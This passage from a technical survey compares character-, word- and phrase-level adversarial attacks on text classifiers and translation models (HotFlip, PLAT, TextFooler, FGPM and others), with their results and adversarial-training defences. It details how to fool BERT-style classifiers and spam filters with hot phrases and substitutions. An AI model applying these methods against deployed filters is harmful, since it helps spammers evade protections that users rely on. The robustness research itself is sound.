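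The averages combine two halves with very different results. Moving the same text into every other class took 3.5 insertions on average, compared with 1.5 in the other half. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the targets in the second half. The lower number is unsurprising if they could pick a convenient class for each text. The whole test uses just 14 texts, all altered by people who knew the method well, so it shows that a skilled attacker can succeed but doesn't give a reliable success rate.

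They then asked 23 students at their university to classify 20 texts each, half of them altered. The students classified 94.2% of the original texts and 94.8% of the altered ones correctly. They were also asked to mark any changes they suspected. They marked 240 places, and 12 of these were among the 594 real changes. That total must count each change once for every student who saw it, since 23 students reading ten altered texts each makes 230 readings, with about 2.6 changes per text.

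The students found only 2% of the changes, which is good evidence that the changes were hard to spot. But the university is in Beijing and the texts were in English, so some students may have missed wording that a native speaker would find odd. They also could not easily have known that an obscure aircraft never appeared in a film.

As in HotFlip's test with readers, accuracy in choosing a class is a weak test of whether a text has kept its meaning. A description of an aircraft still belongs to the same class after an invented film role is added. This hardly matters to a spammer, but a researcher who needs altered texts to say the same thing as the originals would have to exclude the invented facts, and perhaps some of the true ones.

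Each altered text took about 15 minutes to write. Computing the gradients and compiling the lists of phrases for all 14 classes beforehand took 116 hours on a desktop computer, but an attacker has to do this only once. Fifteen minutes is little work for a spammer who sends the same message to a million people, but writing 10,000 altered texts would take about 2,500 hours.

### Finding the same phrases without gradients

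Liang and colleagues also describe a black-box version of the search. The attacker replaces one word at a time with spaces and runs the model on each result. The number of spaces equals the length of the word, because the character model is sensitive to the position of the text that follows. The words whose absence lowers the model's confidence most are the hot sample phrases.

The text about *Edward & Mrs. Simpson* has 70 words, so blanking out each word in turn takes 70 runs of the model, plus one on the original. Blanking out "television" lowered the confidence in Film from 95.5% to 53.3%, and blanking out "British" lowered it to 68.6%. Blanking out the first "Edward" raised it to 98.2%. Unlike the size of a gradient, these changes show whether a word counts for or against the class.

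To list the typical phrases, they blanked out each word of every training text, kept the most influential word from each text, and counted these words by class. About 80% of the hot training phrases matched those from the gradient, and the hot sample phrases for a given text often matched too. Each method also found useful words that the other missed, such as "disappointed" and "terrible" in the product reviews for the gradient, and "beautiful" and "charming" in the film reviews for blanking.

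By Liang and colleagues' account, blanking would have found every phrase in their printed examples from "historic" onwards. The gradient didn't save time either, since the black-box search took 107 hours for the 14 classes. This is surprising, and they don't explain it, because a text of 70 words needs 70 runs with blanking but only one forward and one backward pass with the gradient. The black-box search still requires the training texts and the model's confidence, which a real attacker may not have.

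Later tests on single words support their finding. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, attacked BERT and an LSTM with lists of permitted substitutes, and varied how the attacker chose which words to replace first. In 12 of 15 comparisons, replacing each word with an unknown-word token or deleting it ranked the words at least as well as the gradient's size. The results for BERT with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, were:

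| Texts | Unknown-word token: success | Gradient: success | Random order: success | Unknown-word token: runs | Gradient: runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp reviews | 92.3% | 77.6% | 72.3% | 344 | 189 |
| Film reviews | 53.6% | 56.6% | 48.8% | 58 | 46 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 85.1% | 68.4% | 82.6% | 47 | 25 |

Ranking words by gradient took fewer runs, but on the sentence pairs it did worse than replacing words in random order. One possible reason is that a word can have a large gradient even if removing it makes the model more confident in the correct answer. The ranking isn't always this poor, since Liu and colleagues found with CWBA that choosing words by gradient was far better than choosing them at random.

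### Why a program can't simply take over the writing

Liang and colleagues acknowledged that their attack needs human effort and left its automation to future work. Samanta and Mehta tried to reproduce it as a program the same year, partly to compare it with their own word attack. They found the rules for choosing and using phrases unclear, and said their version may not be exact. It successfully altered only 0.64% of the IMDB reviews and lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

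Judging from their examples, the program mostly introduced misspellings, such as "winer" for "winner" and "tael" for "tale". It didn't search for facts or invent asides. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence about the original attack, though it suggests how much of that attack's success depended on a person's writing.

The gradient is little help in writing a phrase. Under the linear estimate, the gains of separate flips add up, so the best three-word phrase consists of the best word at each position, whether or not the words make sense together. A new phrase may also differ in length from the one it replaces. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) includes an example that changes "The movie" to "The cinematic experience". This moves all the later words, which causes the same problem for the linear estimate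 as inserting a letter.

### Replacing phrases with a language model

A language model can write phrases that fit the surrounding text. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, use one in an attack called PLAT. (The lead author isn't the Lei who studied submodularity.) PLAT works as follows:

1. Use a parser, a program that analyses grammar, to divide the text into phrases, such as noun phrases and verb phrases. Exclude phrases with a deeply nested structure, which tend to be long.
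2. Hide each phrase behind mask tokens and measure how much the probability of the correct class falls. Start with the phrase that causes the largest fall.
3. Replace the phrase with a blank and let BART, a language model trained to fill in missing text, suggest 5,000 phrases. They may be up to three tokens longer than the original.
4. Discard suggestions that are more typical of another class.
5. Run the classifier on the remaining suggestions and keep the one that gives the correct class the lowest probability.
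6. Continue with the next phrase until the prediction changes, for up to 11 phrases.

Step 2 is the black-box search again, applied to whole phrases, and no step uses a gradient from the classifier.

The filter in step 4 replaces the person who would notice that a new phrase changes the correct answer. Lei, Cao and colleagues train a masked language model to predict words in texts of each class. For a suggested phrase b, they multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens in texts of class y, and call the product L(b, y). They keep the phrase only if

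L(b, y) / (the largest L(b, y′) for any other class y′) ≥ 1

where y is the correct class. With made-up numbers, "freshly baked" might have a probability of 0.002 in positive restaurant reviews and 0.0005 in negative ones. The ratio for a positive review is 4, so the phrase passes. If "barely warm" has probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.001, its ratio is 0.1, and the attacker may not use it.

They tested PLAT on BERT classifiers, with 1,000 texts from each dataset. The results for AG's News were:

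| Attack | Unit of change | Success rate | Words edited, relative to length | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler | Single words | 65.5% | 0.29 | 339.0 |
| CLARE | Single words | 68.0% | 0.09 | 97.2 |
| MAYA | Words and phrases | 94.2% | 0.64 | 168.6 |
| StyleAdv | Whole text | 79.6% | 0.97 | 111.3 |
| PLAT | Phrases | 95.7% | 0.34 | 80.3 |

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model (here GPT-2) to predict. The original reports had a perplexity of 62.8. PLAT succeeded most often and produced the most predictable text, although CLARE changed far fewer words. Much of PLAT's fluency comes from replacing phrases. When Lei, Cao and colleagues replaced only single words in Yelp reviews but kept the rest of the method, perplexity rose from 56.8 to 92.8.

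MAYA, a 2021 attack, also divides a sentence into phrases, but it paraphrases each one without considering the words around it. According to *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), the attacker then chooses among the paraphrases based on the classifier's confidence. This attack doesn't need gradients either. The paraphrases can fit poorly. For example, one review complained that the food's quality had "really last year was a big one for the fall".

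### Do the new phrases keep the label?

PLAT's best examples use idioms in which single words suggest the opposite sentiment. In a positive restaurant review, PLAT changed the opening "I love this place" to "I can't recommend Aptopia enough", and the classifier labelled the review negative. A person would understand the new sentence as praise, although the name Aptopia is invented. In a negative review, PLAT changed "has really plummeted" to "has also somewhat plummeted", and the classifier labelled the review positive. CLARE attacked the same sentence by changing "plummeted" to "soared", which contradicts the reviewer.

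Lei, Cao and colleagues also asked people to judge 100 successful attacks on Yelp reviews from each of three methods. PLAT kept the original sentiment in 77.1% of cases, MAYA in 53.5% and CLARE in 49.8%. If these samples are typical, PLAT changed the prediction while keeping the sentiment for about 76% of the reviews it attacked and MAYA for about 52%, a much wider gap than between their reported success rates of 98.4% and 97.0%.

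PLAT did much worse at preserving overall meaning, succeeding in only 39.8% of cases. The filter is designed to protect the class, so a phrase can pass it and still change what the reviewer ate or where. The hand-written attacks had the same weakness, since readers could name the class but the text contained new claims.

PLAT took 160 minutes to alter 100 Yelp reviews on one graphics card, without any human work. It needs enough labelled texts to train the filter.

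### Phrase replacement that still uses gradients

*PAEG* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the gradient both to locate a phrase and to choose its replacement. It alters sentences for training transformer translation models, and replaces whole phrases to avoid the errors caused by treating their words separately. For example, changing "hot" to "warm" in a sentence about a hot dog gives "warm dog", while replacing the whole phrase can give "sausage rolls".

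For each source sentence, the method selects the positions with the largest gradients. BERT suggests ten words for each position in the phrase, which makes 100 combinations for a two-word phrase and 1,000 for a three-word phrase. A dictionary of known phrases then removes the combinations that nobody would write. To rank the rest, Wan and colleagues average the embeddings over the phrase and do the same with the gradients. If d is the difference between the average embedding of the candidate and that of the original phrase, and h is the average gradient, the score is

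(d · h) / (|d| |h|)

The numerator is the usual linear estimate, applied to averages. Dividing it by the lengths of d and h gives the cosine of the angle between them, which removes the linear estimate's bias towards distant words. But a tiny change in exactly the right direction then scores higher than a large change in roughly the right direction, as it does under Papernot and colleagues' rule of matching signs.

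Averaging embeddings allows phrases of different lengths to be compared but discards word order, so two phrases with the same words in a different order have the same average. The score works well enough mainly because BERT and the dictionary have already removed most nonsensical phrases, leaving a short list of plausible ones to choose from using the gradient.

### Later ways of writing the changes

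In 2020, Yoo and colleagues noted that few researchers had studied attacks on phrases or whole sentences. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) lists phrases as one of the four usual levels of attack, along with characters, words and sentences. The newer methods mostly use language models to write the changes. For example, *MPAT* (2024) produces training examples by paraphrasing both whole sentences and their individual phrases. *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation* (2025) describes using language models to revise a text repeatedly, with an objective that balances misclassification against natural wording.

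Later attacks also insert, modify and remove single words automatically. *Frauds Bargain Attack* (2023) uses a masked language model to suggest words to insert or substitute. Removing the word at a given position can produce only one text, while inserting or substituting can produce many, so the method makes removal less likely, which keeps it from repeatedly producing the same text.

*An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023) replaces the search with written instructions. The attacker asks a language model to alter a sentence so that its meaning stays the same but the model itself misclassifies it. The instructions specify one kind of edit, such as replacing at most two words with synonyms, deleting at most two words that add no meaning, or adding at most two neutral words. These edits resemble those Liang and colleagues made by hand, but the attacker needs neither gradients nor a list of hot phrases.

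Adding a harmless phrase isn't enough by itself. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tested a spam filter built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with mild word substitutions, spacing changes and a short added benign phrase. In the cases shown, the filter usually still gave the messages a high probability of being spam. The study didn't select phrases for their influence on the filter, whereas an attacker with a list of hot training phrases would. Liu, Wang and Xiao's results on Jev suggest that the choice of phrase still matters on current models.

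## What characters, words and phrases each gain and cost

The founding papers don't show whether replacing characters, words or phrases works best for an attacker, because each tested its method under different conditions. HotFlip's character attack succeeded on more than 90% of news reports, and its word attack on only 2% of film review sentences. However, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a different classifier for each attack. They also let the attacker change a tenth of the characters in a news report, but at most two words, under strict rules, in a review sentence.

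The other success rates are just as hard to compare. Papernot and colleagues reached 100% on reviews from their training data, with no limit on the number of replaced words. Liang and colleagues wrote their 26 successful texts by hand. Wallace and colleagues' triggers have to work on every review, which is harder than altering one review at a time. However, the attacker doesn't have to find substitutes that fit the text.

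The survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) tried to compare attacks using published results on two shared datasets. It found that attacks with access to gradients generally did better than attacks without. But the models and budgets may have differed between papers, and where a paper reported several results, the survey listed only one of the good ones.

### The levels side by side

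The table compares the three levels for a text of 200 characters and 40 words, assuming an alphabet of 70 characters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

| | Characters | Words | Phrases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Possible single replacements | 13,800 | About 400,000 | About a trillion for each three-word phrase |
| Effect of one replacement on the model | Large if it makes a word unknown or breaks up a token | Depends on the new word, and largest when any word is allowed | Can be larger because several words change together, but the linear estimate is less reliable |
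| Do readers keep the meaning? | Usually. Accuracy in naming the topic fell by 1.8 points under HotFlip | Often not, even with a rule about similarity | Often the class but not the details. PLAT kept the sentiment in 77% of cases and the overall meaning in 40% |
| Visibility | Typos are easy to see, and a spelling checker flags them | No misspellings, but the new word may not fit | Low if the phrase suits the text. Readers found 12 of 594 hand-made changes |
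| Automation | Complete | The search is automatic, but checking the meaning is unreliable | Needs a person or a language model to write the phrase |

The results from human readers can't be used to rank character, word and phrase attacks, because they come from different tests. HotFlip's readers chose among four news topics, PLAT's judges compared altered restaurant reviews with the originals, and Liang and colleagues' students looked for signs of tampering.

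How noticeable a change is also depends on the type of edit. Roth and colleagues note that look-alike characters are either almost impossible to see or very obvious, depending on the font. Wang and colleagues judged from printed examples that synonyms are harder to notice than character edits, although people read misspelled words without much trouble. A reader can notice "oBposition" and still understand the sentence, but may come away with the wrong meaning if a changed word goes unnoticed.

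### One attack with three kinds of replacement

A fairer comparison changes only the kind of replacement. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, did this with systems that translate Czech, German and French into English. They attacked recurrent networks (LSTMs) and transformers, each in a version that reads words and a version that reads subwords. The attacker used the linear estimate to replace three words (or subwords) in each sentence, under one of three rules:

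- Any word in the vocabulary may replace the original.
- Only the ten words with the nearest embeddings may replace it.
- The attacker may only swap two neighbouring letters inside the word, and the result must not be in the vocabulary. If this is impossible, the attacker repeats the last letter.

In the French question "Pourquoi faire cela ?" (Why do this?), the attacker replaced "Pourquoi" with "construisant" (building) under the first rule, "interrogez" (interrogate) under the second, and "Puorquoi" under the third. The second rule doesn't guarantee a related meaning or even correct spelling. In another sentence, the attacker replaced "aussi" with its neighbour "plsu", a typo for "plus" (more).

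Michel and colleagues argue that a good attack on a translation system should preserve the meaning of the source sentence and destroy the meaning of the translation. They measure both with chrF, a score for how many short character sequences two sentences share. The damage to the translation is the relative fall in its similarity to a reference translation:

damage = (similarity before the attack − similarity after it) / similarity before the attack

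The damage is the fraction by which the translation's score falls, or zero if the score rises. The success of an attack is the damage plus the similarity between the original and altered source sentences. For example, if the source sentence keeps a similarity of 0.85 and the translation's score falls from 60 to 45, the damage is 0.25 and the success is 1.10. Changing nothing gives a success of 1, so an attack has to exceed 1 to harm the translation more than the source.

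On a scale of 0 to 100, the averages for French were:

| Model | Permitted replacement | Damage to translation | Similarity of source | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, words | Any word | 25.6 | 74.3 | 99.9 |
| LSTM, words | Near neighbour | 15.2 | 77.6 | 92.8 |
| LSTM, words | Letter swap | 23.6 | 86.6 | 110.2 |
| Transformer, subwords | Any subword | 25.3 | 72.7 | 97.9 |
| Transformer, subwords | Near neighbour | 18.6 | 76.5 | 95.2 |
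| Transformer, subwords | Letter swap | 17.9 | 88.0 | 105.8 |

Letter swaps scored above 100 for all three languages on all four models. Unrestricted word replacement did so only once, by half a point, and replacement with near neighbours never did. By this measure, most of the word attacks harmed the source sentence more than the translation.

On the word-level LSTMs, the near-neighbour rule reduced the attack's damage by about ten points but raised the similarity of the source by only three to eight. Attacks under this rule did more damage to the word-level transformers (18.6 to 20.7) than to the LSTMs (15.0 to 15.6). Michel and colleagues do not establish why.

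Letter swaps do some of their harm because a word model treats every misspelling as the same unknown word. Swaps did less damage to subword models, which can still use the pieces of a misspelled word. On the subword transformers, near neighbours did slightly more damage than swaps in all three languages, so the only advantage of swaps there is that they preserve the source better.

The measure favours letter swaps because a swap leaves most of a word's character sequences intact, while a perfect synonym may share none. Michel and colleagues checked the source sentences with METEOR, which recognises synonyms. By METEOR, near neighbours preserved Czech and German sentences better than swaps did, but not French ones.

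They had chosen chrF because it agreed best with human judges, who rated 900 pairs of French sentences from 0 (completely different meaning) to 5 (same meaning and well written). The ratings correlated at 0.59 with chrF, 0.44 with METEOR and 0.42 with BLEU, but for letter swaps alone the correlation with chrF was only 0.38.

One of their examples shows how the measure can mislead. The attack changed "C'était en Juillet 1969" to "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would understand at once, but the similarity was only 54. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month, but the damage was zero because the reference happened to contain "This is", so the broken translation scored no worse than the original.

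### Projection, HotFlip and TextFooler at equal strength

An attack that rarely succeeds can seem to change texts only slightly, because it needs to alter only the easiest ones. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) therefore tuned six attacks on sentiment classifiers to reduce accuracy to roughly the same level before comparing them in *Elephant in the Room*. They judged the altered texts by their similarity to the originals, their fluency and whether the correct label had stayed the same.

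Three of the attacks are Gong and colleagues' projection methods. HotFlip appears only in its word version. TextFooler doesn't use gradients: it removes each word in turn to find the ones that matter, then tries substitutes that are close in meaning and have the same part of speech. These results are for short Yelp reviews and a recurrent classifier with attention, which was 96.8% accurate before the attack:

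| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Word overlap with original | Similarity of sentence vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM-style steps with projection | 72.7% | 2.7 | −33.6 |
| DeepFool with projection | 72.1% | 3.1 | −28.5 |
| HotFlip, words | 75.3% | 80.0 | 38.1 |
| TextFooler | 73.6% | 88.5 | 84.1 |

Word overlap is measured with BLEU, and the last column is the cosine similarity multiplied by 100. Projection left almost nothing of the original reviews. Xu and colleagues describe its output as word salad and conclude that mapping shifted embeddings directly to words doesn't work for text. They tested versions with and without the sign of the gradient, and neither was consistently better, which suggests that the projection caused the poor output.

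TextFooler's lead over HotFlip is weak evidence about whether gradients are useful. TextFooler requires a minimum similarity between sentence vectors, which is close to what the last column measures. It also used embeddings that other researchers had adjusted to separate synonyms from opposites, while HotFlip used ordinary GloVe embeddings.

HotFlip probably ran under looser constraints in this comparison than in its original test. On short film reviews, a single flip lowered the recurrent classifier's accuracy from 78.8% to 30.1%, compared with 49.9% after one replacement by TextFooler. In the original test, Ebrahimi and colleagues' constraints allowed successful attacks on only 2% of such sentences, with up to two flips. The two tests used different classifiers, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

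When TextFooler and HotFlip replaced the same number of words, neither attack was always stronger. On short Yelp reviews, TextFooler lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points and HotFlip by 4. On longer ones, HotFlip lowered it by 7 points and TextFooler by 4.

The gradient's clearest benefit was speed. HotFlip took 0.3 seconds per short Yelp review and 0.6 seconds per long one, while TextFooler took 1.0 and 8.0 seconds. TextFooler has to run the classifier for each word it removes and each substitute it tries, so it takes more time on longer texts.

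Xu and colleagues also asked crowd workers to judge 50 altered reviews for each attack and strength. Only TextFooler, of the three attacks tested, produced good paraphrases of the short Yelp reviews. HotFlip's texts read almost as naturally as the originals when the attack was mild, but less so when it was stronger. HotFlip's high word overlap with the originals had hidden its poor paraphrasing, because changing a single word can reverse a review's meaning.

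This experiment doesn't compare characters with words. Xu and colleagues left out HotFlip's character flips because their classifiers read whole words and would have treated a misspelling as an unknown word. Michel and colleagues' word-level results have the same problem, so their subword results are the better guide.

### Combining levels

An attacker can also choose among several kinds of edit at each step. TextBugger chooses between character and word edits, and MAYA between word and phrase edits. If the search were perfect, extra options could never weaken the attack, since the attacker could ignore them.

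The extra options don't necessarily produce better texts. In tests by Lei, Cao and colleagues, MAYA preserved the sentiment of restaurant reviews less often than PLAT, which replaces only phrases. An attacker who always picks the most damaging option may favour edits that change the correct answer, and a longer list of options contains more of these edits.

PLAT provides a cleaner comparison between words and phrases. Its texts became less fluent when it could replace only single words. Replacing a phrase lets the attacker change neighbouring words together, which helps them fit one another.

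Tests comparing character and word edits on recent models measure narrower effects. *Small Data, Big Noise* found that character edits often shift a sentence's embedding further than word replacements do. Michel and colleagues found that letter swaps did slightly less damage to subword transformers' translations than near-neighbour replacements did. These results seem to conflict, but one measures embedding shift and the other translation error, and the edits differed too. Neither result shows whether character or word edits do more damage to the large language models now in use.

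### When the correct answer changes

Many successful word attacks may not reveal an error in the model, because the attacker has turned praise into criticism or the reverse. Xu and colleagues found that all the attacks in their human test sometimes changed the opinion in this way, especially on short reviews with a clear opinion. In Hauser and colleagues' study, human judgements implied that hardly any of the successful word substitutions on BERT preserved meaning.

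Xu and colleagues describe a trade-off in which stronger attacks preserve the sentiment less well, but in their results HotFlip's and TextFooler's texts agreed with the original sentiment more often at the higher strength. With 50 texts per condition, this could be chance. Or the first reviews on which a weak attack succeeds may be those in which a single word expresses the whole opinion.

Automatic similarity scores don't reliably catch these cases. *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers* (2024) includes several attacks on the positive review "I love that it keeps the wine cold". All three of these altered versions made the classifier predict a negative review:

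| Altered review | Similarity score |
| --- | --- |
| I not love that it keeps the wine cold. | 0.96 |
| I doubt that it keeps the wine cold. | 0.92 |
| In my opinion, it keeps the wine cold! | 0.82 |

The first two reverse the reviewer's opinion or question the claim, so the new prediction is reasonable. The third is still favourable, so the classifier is clearly wrong only there. A filter that required a similarity of 0.9 would keep the two bad examples and discard the good one. This shows that a high threshold isn't enough, but not how often such reversals occur, because these are selected examples from a paper that proposes the third method.

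The usual response is to impose stricter constraints. Roth and colleagues recommend counter-fitted embeddings, the kind TextFooler uses. Counter-fitting moves synonyms closer together and pushes apart words that are merely related, including opposites such as "fast" and "slow". But each word still has a single embedding, whichever sense the writer intended. A language model can suggest replacements based on the rest of the sentence, but a word that fits the sentence may still reverse its meaning.

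Constraints also reduce the number of successful attacks, as HotFlip's 41 word-level examples show. If most of the successes they rule out changed the text's correct answer, the lower success rate is the better estimate of how often the model errs.

An altered text doesn't have to mean exactly the same as the original. In an example from Roth and colleagues' survey, an attacker changes "Save me it's over 100°F" to "Save me it's over 102°F", and the German translation gives the temperature as 22°C. A strict rule about meaning would reject this attack, but the model has made a serious error, since 22°C is wrong for both sentences. Similarly, a news report with an altered date still belongs to the same category.

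A better test would therefore be whether the model's output is wrong for the altered text. For classification, people can label that text without seeing the original, as HotFlip's readers did with news topics. Michel and colleagues' sum is harder to use for classification. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so if it was right before, the damage of a successful attack is always 1. Any similarity above zero then takes the sum above 1, even if the altered text means the opposite of the original. Michel and colleagues acknowledge that classification needs a different threshold.

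The objection is weakest for character edits that don't produce another real word, and strongest for edits to single words that carry a review's opinion. For phrases, its strength depends on the person or filter that checks them. Universal triggers leave the original text unchanged, but the words they add can still express an opinion.

### How much of FGSM remains

*Towards Variable-Length Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes most white-box attacks on text as following FGSM, citing HotFlip for characters, Papernot and colleagues and Wallace and colleagues for words, and Liang and colleagues for phrases. Wang and colleagues also put the attacks by Papernot and colleagues and by Liang and colleagues under FGSM, but they put HotFlip under optimisation. They put Gong and colleagues' attack under optimisation too, although it applies FGSM directly to word embeddings.

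Roth and colleagues classify the components of attacks instead of whole attacks, because many attacks differ in only one component. FGSM can be broken down the same way into four components: it computes the input gradient, maximises the linear estimate, uses only the gradient's sign, and takes a single step.

| Method | Input gradient | Linear estimate | Sign | Single step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
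| FGSM on images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Papernot and colleagues, words | Yes, of an output instead of the loss | No, it matches directions only | Yes | No, it replaces words in turn until the class changes |
| Ebrahimi and colleagues, characters and words | Yes | Yes | No | No, it searches with new gradients |
| Wallace and colleagues, triggers | Yes, averaged over texts | Yes, to make a shortlist | No | No, it repeats the search |
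| Liang and colleagues, phrases | Yes | No, only the gradient's size | No | No, people make the edits |

All four text methods keep FGSM's use of the input gradient, but each changes something else. Liang and colleagues' method is the furthest from FGSM, despite its place in Wang and colleagues' classification. It finds hot phrases using the size of each gradient and discards the sign, which is the only part FGSM keeps.

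HotFlip is arguably the closest equivalent of FGSM for text. Both methods use a linear approximation to choose the permitted change with the largest estimated increase in loss. FGSM can change every input number slightly, while HotFlip can only replace one token with another. HotFlip can also be called an optimisation method because it searches for several flips that work well together, but FGSM solves an optimisation problem too.

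The sign can even be useful in a text attack. Michel and colleagues report that their attacks improved when they replaced the gradient h with its signs, although they give no figures. Their score then becomes

(e_b − e_a) · sign(h)

Keeping only the signs of the gradient would leave many tokens tied with one-hot vectors, but usually doesn't with embeddings, because the candidates' embeddings differ from the present word's by different amounts. In the earlier example with h = (−2, −1), replacing "good" with "bad" scored 2.0 and replacing it with "film" scored 0.6. With signs only, the scores are 1.3 and 0.8, so "bad" still scores higher.

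This score selects the word that lies furthest in the direction of an FGSM step. Unlike Papernot and colleagues' rule, it keeps the size of the embedding difference, so a tiny move in the right direction no longer scores higher than a large one. Taking the gradient's sign also prevents a position with very large gradients from dominating the choice of which word to replace. That may explain the improvement, but Michel and colleagues don't test it.

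## Training models on replaced tokens

In adversarial training, developers use these attacks on their own models during training and teach the models to answer the altered texts correctly. The attack must be fast because developers have to keep producing new altered texts. The model's parameters change at every training step, so a text that fooled it earlier may no longer work.

FGSM made this practical for images. Earlier attacks solved a slow optimisation problem for each image, whereas FGSM needs one backward pass. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

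training loss = α · L(x) + (1 − α) · L(x + ε · sign(g)), with α = 0.5

Adversarial training reduced a maxout network's error on FGSM images of handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error on clean images also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the trained network misclassified an attacked image, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

Random noise of the same size did not work as a substitute. Networks trained on noisy images still had error rates of 86.2% or 90.4% under FGSM, depending on the kind of noise.

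### Adding noise to embeddings

The easiest way to adapt this to text is to leave the words alone and alter their embeddings. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, did this with an LSTM. They limit the overall length of the change to ε, so the best change under the linear estimate is proportional to the gradient h:

δ = ε · h / |h|

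They also rescale the embeddings to a standard size. Otherwise the model could learn embeddings so large that a change of length ε would be negligible.

An attacker who can only submit text could never produce the altered vectors, so Miyato and colleagues don't present the method as a defence. They use it to make the classifier more accurate on ordinary texts, and it worked well on IMDB film reviews:

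| Training | Error on IMDB |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 7.39% |
| Random noise on the embeddings | 7.20% |
| Gradient-based noise | 6.21% |
| Gradient-based noise, including unlabelled reviews | 5.91% |

The method in the last row penalises any change in the model's output when the embeddings change, so it doesn't need labels. But it raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes, which has few labelled reviews, from 17.9% to 19.1%.

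Training with gradient-based noise also separated some opposites. "Bad" was the third nearest neighbour of "good" in the ordinary model and the 19th in the model trained with noise. If a small step from "good" led to "bad", the model couldn't resist the noise and still give the right answer for both words.

### Training on real flips

Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on texts that HotFlip had altered. They replaced 20% of the characters in each training text and left out insertions and deletions, which take longer to generate.

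Even with flips alone, the full attack would have been too slow. Flipping 20% of a 200-character text means 40 flips, and a beam search with a width of ten would take about 400 forward and 400 backward passes. The researchers trained on 108,000 texts for up to 25 epochs, which would have required up to 2.7 million attacks. They therefore computed one gradient per text and made all the highest-scoring flips at once.

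They compared the result with Miyato and colleagues' method, adapted to character embeddings, and with training on random character changes:

| Training | Success rate of the attack | Error on clean texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 98.16% | 8.27% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 87.43% | 8.03% |
| Random character changes | 95.63% | 8.60% |
| HotFlip | 69.32% | 7.65% |

As with images, random changes hardly helped. HotFlip training helped most, probably because a flip changes the input to another letter, while the noise leaves it somewhere between letters. But the comparison favours HotFlip because the test attack used only flips, the same edit used in training. The test doesn't show whether the model also became more resistant to insertions and deletions. The improvement on clean texts was about 47 of the 7,600 test texts, and some of it could be due to chance.

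The attack still succeeds on 69% of texts, which Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge is a serious problem. They attribute this mainly to the attacker's use of beam search in the test, which is stronger than the shortcut used in training. A model can learn to handle the texts the shortcut produces and still fail on those that only beam search finds.

### A fast attack with synonyms

Attacks that replace words with synonyms were even harder to use in training, because most of them run the model on every candidate. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, use the gradient instead. (They aren't the authors of the 2019 survey.) Their attack, FGPM, works as follows:

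1. For each word in the original text, list the words within a distance of 0.5 in a counter-fitted embedding table, which keeps opposites apart. These lists stay fixed, so repeated replacements can't drift away from the original meaning.
2. Compute the gradient h at each word and score every synonym b of the present word a by (e_b − e_a) · h.
3. Make the replacement with the highest score in the whole text.
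4. Repeat with a new gradient until the model errs or the attack reaches its limit of 25% of the words.

FGPM scores synonyms with the usual linear estimate, so it is close to the word version of HotFlip with a different rule for which words are permitted. "Projection" here means measuring how far a synonym lies in the direction of the gradient, not Gong and colleagues' search for the nearest word.

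Wang and colleagues claim that FGPM is about 20 times faster than the fastest earlier synonym attack. That figure compares average times over nine combinations of dataset and model, and the advantage varied widely. FGPM took 29 seconds to alter 200 news texts for an LSTM, while the earlier attack took 643 seconds, about 22 times as long. For an LSTM that classified questions from Yahoo! Answers, the earlier attack took about 12 times as long. The most damaging attack in the comparison, a genetic algorithm that combines and mutates altered texts, took 47,142 seconds on the news texts. It reduced the LSTM's accuracy only slightly more than FGPM did, to 26.5% compared with 31.0%.

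For training, Wang and colleagues add a term to Goodfellow and colleagues' loss that penalises differences between the logits for the original text and those for the altered one. The table gives accuracy without an attack and under the genetic algorithm:

| Texts and model | Ordinary training: no attack | Ordinary training: attacked | FGPM training: no attack | FGPM training: attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
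| AG's News, convolutional | 92.3% | 30.0% | 91.8% | 88.0% |
| AG's News, LSTM | 92.6% | 26.5% | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 72.3% | 3.5% | 71.0% | 62.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 75.1% | 5.5% | 74.2% | 67.5% |

These results are much better than those from HotFlip training, and accuracy on clean texts fell by about one percentage point or less. The genetic algorithm doesn't use gradients, so the models' resistance to it can't be explained by gradients that have become too small to be useful. The extra term also helped, as the convolutional news model was only 75.0% accurate under the same attack without it.

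However, the model's task is easier than in HotFlip's test, because the attacker can only choose from short lists of synonyms and the model is trained on such synonyms throughout. The results under attack also come from samples of just 200 texts, and Wang and colleagues didn't test the models against typos or words outside the lists.

### What surviving an attack doesn't prove

If an attack fails, the text may still have a damaging variant that the attack didn't find. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, measured this gap by trying every permitted variant. They used a small convolutional network that classifies film review sentences by their characters, and allowed up to three typos, each replacing a letter with a neighbouring key:

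| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Correct on every variant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| Random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
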